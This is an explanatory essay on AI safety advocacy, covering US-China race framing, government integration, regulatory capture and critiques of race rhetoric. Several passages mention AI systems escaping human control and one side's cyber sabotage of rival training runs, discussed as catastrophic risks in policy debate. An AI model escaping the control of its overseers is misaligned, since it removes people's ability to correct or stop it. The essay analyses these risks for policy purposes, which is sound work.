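# Race arguments, government involvement and industry influence in AI safety advocacy

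## What the dispute is about and how it began

Safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments and companies to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control. Most advocates agree that the danger is serious but disagree on two political questions. One is whether rivalry between the United States and China is a reason to bring safety work closer to the state, with its money, secrecy and legal powers. The other is whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, steer the safety agenda for their own benefit.

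The advocates are a mixed group. Some are researchers at universities or at non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute organise open letters and lobby legislators. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, and the largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Some of the best-known advocates work for AI developers. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, helps to fund Public First, a political network that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The second question is hard largely because the person asking for a rule may run a company that the rule would bind or protect.

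### What people mean by an AI race

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side will win. People who speak of an "AI race" in this sense often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

The claim that states are competing is the easiest to document. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan in which it called AI "a new focus of international competition", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also committed itself to "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American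 Security, a Washington think tank. A government can compete for industry and prestige in this way without believing that the competition will end with a winner.

The claim that winning would be decisive is much stronger. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, made it in 2017 when he said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Grace Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) attributes a version of it to leading AI companies and their investors. In that version, whoever leads in AI will control information, economic development and scientific research, and the shift may be irreversible because the capabilities compound. Even a short lead over the next country could then become permanent. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) makes an earlier objection. It compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and argues that a technology with so many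 uses produces many overlapping contests, none of which settles the others. That argument predates today's language models, and it leaves open whether AI that speeds up AI research would behave like electricity.

The third claim, that safety rules must therefore yield, is a conclusion about policy that does not follow from the first two alone. It needs a further premise, such as that the rules would delay development enough to lose the lead. People who accept the first two claims can also conclude almost the opposite, that the state must take charge of so powerful a technology. Werner believes AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage in it, but she still argues for international cooperation because she thinks talk of a race pushes China to accelerate.

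Werner calls the political effect of race framing "securitization". A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the nation's survival, and if the audience accepts this, measures that were hard to justify become legitimate. She regards competition with China as nearly the only argument that now wins support from both American parties for spending government resources. She suspects some companies and investors of using this argument for profit, but she also thinks the early writings of Amodei and of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, show a real conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game.

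*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) drew an early distinction between talk of a race and an actual race, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict. The term "AI race" is also ambiguous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists it among the main sources of catastrophe, but uses it to mean any competitive environment that compels actors to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, which would include commercial rivalry between two companies in the same city.

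### Forms of government integration

Government integration means closer ties between the state and AI safety work or AI developers. Some forms give the state more control than others.

A government is least involved when it sets up a testing body that examines models with the developer's agreement and cannot stop a release. Britain and the United States announced such institutes in late 2023. Contracts create a closer relationship because the developer comes to rely on ministries or armed forces for some of its revenue. Classified cooperation adds security clearances and limits on what staff may publish. Werner thinks that protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from Chinese theft would probably require top-secret security levels for frontier development and its data centres, and that even this might fail.

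Once a government has the legal power to license or block models, developers can no longer decline to take part. A state-run project goes further, and the usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Werner recalls that officials in that period told many physicists to get in line or get out of the way. Governments need not move through these forms of involvement in order. For example, a defence ministry can buy from a developer whose models no public body has tested.

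AI companies can also influence the government. Contracts and shared testing give officials information about the models, and they give companies access to the officials who may later write rules for them.

### Regulatory capture and agenda-setting

The suspicion that companies shape their own regulation has a long history in economics. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in his article, although later writers attached it to him.

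Stigler named four things that an industry may want from the state:

- direct subsidies
- control over the entry of new rivals
- help against substitute products, or for complementary ones
- price-fixing with legal force behind it

He was most interested in control over entry. Existing firms often prefer a barrier to entry over a cash subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. In his example, American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, had admitted no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

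Stigler compared rules with interests by testing whether the number of trucks on farms, the average length of railway hauls and the quality of roads predicted the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to railways. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. This is respectable evidence that rules followed interests, but weaker evidence about who brought the rules about. The road-quality result fits a public-interest account just as well.

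Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, press on exactly this gap. For them capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
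3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to bring the change about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this test, a benefit to the industry is weak evidence of capture, since it may result from coincidence, officials' mistakes, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit some firms. Almost any regulation redistributes money, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they think observers currently diagnose capture far too often. They have doubts about the third step even for the airline regulator, which they consider the closest to a proven American case.

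They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefit without cancelling it. This distinction matters for AI because critics often treat capture as reason enough to have no regulation. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the later views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who gives the example of drug approval in the United States. Proving a drug safe and effective costs a great deal, and large firms can afford it more easily than small ones. An AI licence could favour large developers in the same way, whether or not any developer intended it.

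There are reasons to expect regulatory capture in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the gap in knowledge between companies and officials, who must ask for expertise from firms with a stake in the answer. Groups outside the industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists universities, healthcare, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose interests AI may threaten, and who might want a regulator to restrain it. These are reasons to watch closely for capture, but they would not satisfy the three-part test.

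Regulatory capture can also mean a lack of rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts' main worries were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. They named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews.

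Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies people consider at all, before anyone writes a rule. The classic account is *Two Faces of Power*, by the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1962). It argues that people exercise power visibly when they take part in a decision and win, and less visibly when they sustain values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate. Their example is a citizens' commission in New Haven, Connecticut, that never vetoed the mayor's proposals. The researcher Robert Dahl had earlier concluded that the commission was nearly powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

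The record of decisions looks the same in both cases, so agenda-setting is equally hard to prove and to rule out. It also differs from capture on intent, which comes up repeatedly in arguments about AI companies. Carpenter and Moss require intent for capture, whereas Bachrach and Baratz held that people may dominate an agenda without knowing it. If a developer's staff sincerely fear catastrophe and their fears crowd out other people's concerns, the developer could be setting the agenda without this counting as capture.

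### From China's plan to the 2026 midterms

- July 2017: China's State Council released its AI plan, and governments and markets worldwide took notice, as DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* records.
- Early 2019: The White House launched the American AI Initiative, and the US Department of Defense issued an AI strategy.
- March 2023: Months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
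- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- July 2024: Altman argued in the *Washington Post* that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger other countries, and called for large investments in infrastructure through partnerships between government and companies.
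- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.
- December 2025: Leading the Future, a political network that opposes state-level AI rules, released its first candidate advertisements, one of which left out AI and spoke only of technology investment in the race to beat China, as Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported.
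- November 2026: Democrats won the midterm elections, several of them after campaigning against data centres or the AI industry, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe, while Public First and Leading the Future both claimed successes.

Four positions recur in these years, and a person can hold more than one. Some advocates want to ally with the state because they think the race is real and that only governments have the money, security and authority to make safety keep up with it. Others reject the race framing, including the contributors to a Cambridge University essay series, who warn in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that the framing can be self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate. People who distrust regulators suspect that rules will serve to shut out rivals,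 and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists regulatory capture among its reasons against a central government regulator for AI. Critics of the industry suspect that talk of powerful AI helps companies avoid regulation. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that images of an all-powerful machine feed competition between nations, attract investment and weaken the case for regulating the companies.

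## The case for working closely with government because the race is real

The advocates who want to ally with the state fear two things at once: a catastrophe caused by AI, and a world in which China controls the most capable systems. They think a secure lead for the United States or its allies would reduce both dangers. A lead is the time by which one country is ahead of the next in AI capability. The argument runs as follows:

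1. Advanced AI could give the country that controls it decisive power over other countries.
2. A rival will build it even if one's own side stops.
3. A secure lead gives the country in front time to solve safety problems before anyone else reaches the dangerous stage.
4. Only a state can protect model weights from foreign spies, fund the work at scale and negotiate with another state.
5. People who want AI to be safe should therefore work closely with the government of the leading democracy.

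Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that superintelligence would give decisive military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to put billions of automated scientists to work and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. He credits the American-led coalition with roughly that advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000, although the two armies were of similar size.

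The comparison depends on a rate of compression that nobody has observed, and Aschenbrenner admits that practical frictions could slow it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in one model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Aschenbrenner argues that AI-run robot factories would soon remove a rival's industrial advantage too, but this is another forecast, not evidence for the first.

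Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could compete by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and stealing American methods. He noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States had. He said he did not know the Chinese government's intentions, so his argument about whether China would carry on alone rests on what it could do and would be tempted to do, not on evidence of what its leaders want from AI.

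He has little hope for a treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side very little. If a few months of secret AI work could decide the outcome, both sides would know that cheating would gain them a great deal.

The claim that only a state can do the work is strongest for negotiation, since companies cannot sign treaties or offer another government security guarantees. It is much weaker for money. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, but he also expected big technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions each, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported. Public money may matter more for safety research that no customer will pay for.

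Most of these writers emphasize security. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. He expects adequate protection to require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure government rooms and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier American lab, which outsiders cannot easily check. If true, this is a good reason for the state to help with security, but it could do so at private sites without taking over the research.

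### What a lead buys

Suppose one country is L months ahead of its rival. It reaches a dangerous stage first, such as having AI systems that can run AI research on their own, and pauses for P months to work on safety. If the rival continues at the same speed, the leader's remaining lead is L − P months when it resumes.

If P is smaller than L, the leader finishes its safety work before the rival reaches the dangerous stage. If P is larger than L, the rival gets there first, P − L months before the leader resumes, and perhaps without having done any comparable safety work. Aschenbrenner considers two years a healthy lead and two months no margin at all, and he gives six months as an example of a delay that safety might require. With his numbers, the cases look like this:

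| Lead (L) | Pause (P) | Position when the leader resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | Leader is still 18 months ahead |
| 6 months | 6 months | The two are level |
| 2 months | 6 months | Rival reached the dangerous stage 4 months ago |
| 24 months, but spies take the weights as the pause begins | 6 months | Rival has had the dangerous model for almost 6 months |

The last row shows why so much of this argument is about spying. A rival that copies the weights can skip the work behind them, so L falls to the time it takes to get the stolen model running, and any pause is then longer than the lead. Stealing methods removes only part of the lead. If stolen secrets save the rival 20 months of research, a 24-month lead shrinks to four months, too short for a six-month pause.

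However, a country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. A country with nine times the computing power can run many more copies of the same model, both for research and across its economy. On this view, theft would erase the research lead but leave much of the American advantage in place.

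The simple sum also assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from published techniques, from efficiency gains American developers have already proven, and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A pause by the leader would give them less to copy. If the rival moved at half speed during the pause, a six-month lead would survive any pause shorter than 12 months. If the rival kept moving at full speed, a six-month pause would use up almost all of the present lead.

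ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways of slowing down. Limiting the computing power or automated research available to American developers would shrink the American lead over China, though probably not eliminate it. If developers instead kept building but delayed each release for more testing, the true gap might stay the same or even widen. No government has tried either policy, but if these estimates are roughly right, the United States could regulate without a state-run project and without first reaching an agreement with China.

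Two other quantities matter as much as L. The first is how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), thinks that denying China chips and chipmaking equipment could hold it back for a few years at most. If learning to control superintelligence takes ten years, that lead would be too short. The second is the gap between companies in the same country. A developer that is two years ahead of China but one month ahead of a domestic competitor can pause alone for only a month before that competitor passes it. To use the national lead, the companies would have to pause together, and a government can require that. This seems to me a better safety argument for state involvement than the one about money.

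### How the proposals differ

The main proposals share much of this reasoning but give the state very different jobs.

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also argues that the project is the only sane option and should start early. The arrangement he imagines need not involve nationalisation and would be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading developers would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share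 of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on Chinese AI.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed a similar idea in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* lists the recommendation among growing calls for the government to help secure frontier research. Critics think the Commission's plan aims more at supremacy than at safety, and a project with that aim would have less reason to pause for six months.

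In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei leaves AI development to companies and gives governments the task of keeping democracies ahead through what he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Amodei says this would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, but he does not propose merging them. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

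In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue against trying to get decisively ahead. They argue that China would not wait quietly for an American project to succeed, because it would face either American domination or an AI that had escaped control. A large desert facility would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack. They expect each power to sabotage any rival that bids for monopoly, first through covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, through strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

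Under MAIM, fear of sabotage creates the time for safety work, whether or not anyone has a lead. If both sides pause, neither loses its relative position. A state would need spies, cyber forces and clear warnings about what it would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres placed far from cities and open enough to inspection that neither side has to guess. Alongside deterrence, they want states to keep AI chips from terrorists and to compete in chip manufacturing and drones.

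*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow both sides but doubts that it could halt progress for good. It also warns of military escalation. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. This puts MAIM in serious conflict with Aschenbrenner's plan, because the strict security he wants for the weights would also make quiet sabotage harder and so push MAIM toward missile strikes.

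Amodei has changed his position on speed since 2024, when *Machines of Loving Grace* recommended scaling quickly. In early 2026 he still called substantially slowing the technology untenable, but he argued that chip controls would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models, partly because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He still thinks democracies should be ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he regards the size of the American lead as a limit on how far democracies can slow down. Anthropic's 2026 statement about two scenarios for 2028 also holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

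Wang's public emphasis shifted within weeks. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By March he had co-authored a strategy that warns against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since the strategy also calls for the United States to compete hard, but a reader would expect different policies from each. Hendrycks has been more consistent, since he already warned of AI races in his 2023 overview.

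It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner or the Commission would make the same recommendation today. The date by which Aschenbrenner predicted a government project has not yet arrived. He also warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the public cannot easily tell whether he was right, because a successful theft might stay secret.

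### Three objections

**The leader will use its lead to go faster.** L − P is useful only if somebody chooses a P greater than zero. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of losing the race to push officials towards zero, until they tolerate a risk of losing control above 10 per cent. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Researchers have studied the same pressure in more detail using formal models of races.

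Aschenbrenner and Amodei reply that the pressure is worst when the race is close, so a long lead leaves room for caution. That is plausible, but having room to pause does not make anyone pause. Kumari reports that Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States is ahead of China and must stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins". He used the lead as a reason to keep going, which fits the objection. Amodei himself complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. His own call to slow down is evidence on the other side, since he heads a leading developer. But companies cannot use a national lead for safety if their government opposes it. Advocates of this strategy should also say in advance how long a lead must be before the pause begins, because otherwise any lead can seem too short.

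**Secrecy weakens outside scrutiny.** Academics, journalists and independent testers would find it harder to examine a project with vetted staff in guarded rooms. A researcher who thought a model unsafe might be unable to say so in public. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent because, as Aschenbrenner notes, Congress and even the vice president did not know about it. He suggests that this time Congress should take part and the Senate should confirm key officials. He also points out that leading developers already keep their most important methods secret, so leaving the work to them would not make it fully open.

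The measures proposed in these replies would let elected politicians see the project, but they would do little for outside scientists, who are more likely to notice a flawed safety test. A better reply is that secrecy can be selective. Weights and training methods have to stay secret to protect the lead, but test results and accounts of accidents often do not. Amodei's proposal to place third-party evaluators inside companies fits this approach, because the evaluators could examine the models without the weights leaving the company. It is uncertain whether security agencies would accept such evaluators in a classified project, or let them publish their findings. Openness also matters for deterrence, since a rival that cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst and attack.

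One objection is that a single national project would concentrate power, and whoever commanded it might use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign ones. Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is worse, because private chief executives would hold military power without any public mandate. He argues that the United States controls nuclear weapons through courts, elections, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by letting many companies own them. In his view, these checks have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested.

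This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but it relies on a safeguard that Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove. He warns that a dictator's robotic soldiers and police would obey perfectly, so the dictator would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. Americans could not count on the same machines to refuse an illegal order from their president. Amodei takes this problem more seriously. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the possible abusers of its power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, including his own.

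He would therefore arm democracies with AI but ban its use for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and might give branches of government other than the executive direct oversight of the most powerful systems. *America's Superintelligence Project* also argues that a national project would need checks so that no one person or group controlled the technology. These checks would have to work while the project was secret and officials believed they were in a race, and be in place before the systems were powerful enough for their controllers to ignore the checks.

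## The case that race talk makes AI more dangerous

Advocates who want to ally with the state usually assume that the race exists whether or not anyone talks about it. Their critics argue that the talk itself changes what governments and companies do, so it can cause harm even where no race existed before. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in 2018. They considered the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, which could leave one group with unchecked power. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's national plan and competition between companies for a small pool of researchers.

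In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh went further. He concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He warns that the story could become self-fulfilling. Whether China is racing is a separate question.

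Rendall and colleagues say the United States could lose the race or provoke a war, or AI could escape everyone's control. They doubt that the United States or China, both nuclear powers, would attack the other over research that looks harmless, partly because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The risk would rise if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They also think Aschenbrenner's plan skips some difficult steps. The United States would have to want safety rules, reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, and then make China accept those rules or disarm it without intolerable losses.

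Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that racing might leave a country worse off even if it cared only about itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at a careful pace a country has a 50 per cent chance of being first, and whoever is first has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system. The country's chance of being first and keeping control is then 45 per cent. If racing raises its chance of being first to 70 per cent but the risk of losing control to 40 per cent, that figure falls to 42 per cent. If the risk rises only to 20 per cent, the figure increases to 56 per cent, and racing is the better choice. The result depends heavily on how much racing adds to the risk, which nobody has measured for superintelligence.

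These works are not fully independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the *Transformer* article on Silicon Valley and the AI race, and both Rendall and colleagues and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri cite him. But his view has support beyond this group. The Cambridge anthology against the race framing, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) presented in June, includes essays by the strategist Lawrence Freedman and Japan's former foreign minister Kono Taro.

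### A rival that takes the talk seriously

The most direct danger is that a rival hears race talk as a statement of intent and speeds up. Scholars of international relations call this kind of problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs, argued that the perception of a race could prompt every country to deploy unsafe systems. Its argument does not depend on superintelligence, because the threat it describes comes from people rather than rebellious machines.

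The best-documented case of one side reacting to the other's words is the American response to China's 2017 plan. Transformer reports that after the plan was published, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the United States faced a contest at least as consequential as the space race. American technology and defence companies soon cited China in their own appeals to Congress and the Pentagon.

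There is less evidence of an effect in the other direction. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This single second-hand remark suggests that the plan weakened safety advocates in China, but it does not show that the Chinese government sped up. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

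The effect of race talk is also hard to separate from the effect of policy. When the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Chinese firms stockpiled chips and worked harder to develop their own, and they would have had reason to do so even if American officials had never mentioned a race. Washington later loosened some of those controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently acted like a country in a race. Chinese leaders also use competitive language of their own. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

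The Cold War "missile gap" shows how a mistaken belief in a race can contribute to an arms build-up. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, drawing on new satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, so the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration still went on with a build-up that produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union greatly enlarged its own force later in the decade, though it had other reasons too, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

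The belief was wrong, but Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles had given people some reason to hold it. It continued to influence policy after the evidence had changed. Similarly, the United States built the atomic bomb despite the dangers partly because it feared a German one, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), but Germany had surrendered before the first test in July 1945.

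A mistake about who is ahead in AI would probably be harder to correct than one about missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that current tests of it are imprecise. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show how capable the models inside it are, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was behind.

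### Regulation as disloyalty

Race talk also changes the domestic debate over regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Once people accept this, he argues, leniency towards developers becomes the only patriotic option, and anyone who proposes a safety rule has to show that it will not help China.

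Examples of the race argument are easy to find. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the language of national rivalry in their 2025 submissions on federal AI policy, though their requests differed.

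The claim that the race argument decides outcomes is mostly an inference. California's governor vetoed the bill, but its opponents also had objections unrelated to China. Nor does the argument always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without it, but the ban did not become law. Abiri sees a similar influence in Beijing, which dropped a licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, but he concedes that the evidence there is more circumstantial because officials deliberate in private.

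Abiri then accepts national security as the test and asks whether deregulation would pass it. It would need to satisfy three conditions:

- A burst of speed must produce a lasting lead.
- Safety rules must slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first must add more security than hasty deployment takes away.

His evidence against a lasting lead comes mainly from Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

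These figures are old and probably overstate the convergence, because an exam can no longer show a difference between two models once both approach full marks. But ChinaTalk's more recent estimate of six to seven months still implies a short lead, so Abiri's general point holds.

Abiri's case that rules barely slow development is weaker, because much of his evidence comes from other industries. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and provided more resources. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but its reviews still take months. Abiri also cites a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which was passed after the 2008 financial crisis and raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His evidence from AI is more direct. Chinese regulators delayed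 Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months for a security assessment, which is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers face no restraints.

Abiri's real disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over the condition about security. Abiri argues that if rivals catch up within months, a country accepts lasting risks for a temporary advantage, and its adversaries get the dangerous capabilities anyway. He allows that accepting those risks could be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. Aschenbrenner believes it would be, so data showing that past leads were short will not persuade him. He would need a reason to think that losing a short lead in superintelligence would also be harmless.

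### Suspicion of joint safety work

No country benefits if its rival loses control of a powerful AI system, so even enemies have a reason to share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think research on keeping AI under control could be shared in the same way, and that bringing more Chinese experts into international safety forums would be a good first step.

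Race talk makes contact with Chinese scientists politically risky. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

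The attacks on Sanders are documented, but nobody can count the researchers or officials who avoided such meetings for fear of similar treatment. The hostility did not rule out official contact. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering formal talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

Abiri also blames race thinking for the weakness of international agreements. He notes that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley declaration was to meet again. But governments often avoid binding limits on technologies they value, with or without talk of a race, so the declaration is poor evidence that race thinking is to blame.

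### Advocates who borrow the argument

The critics' most uncomfortable charge is against fellow safety advocates, who may present testing, security or chip controls as ways to beat China in order to be heard in Washington. Chatham House (2023) warned that a race posture could turn ethical principles into a means of getting ahead, when they should be an end in themselves. A safety rule justified as a way to beat China is easy to discard when someone claims that it slows the country down.

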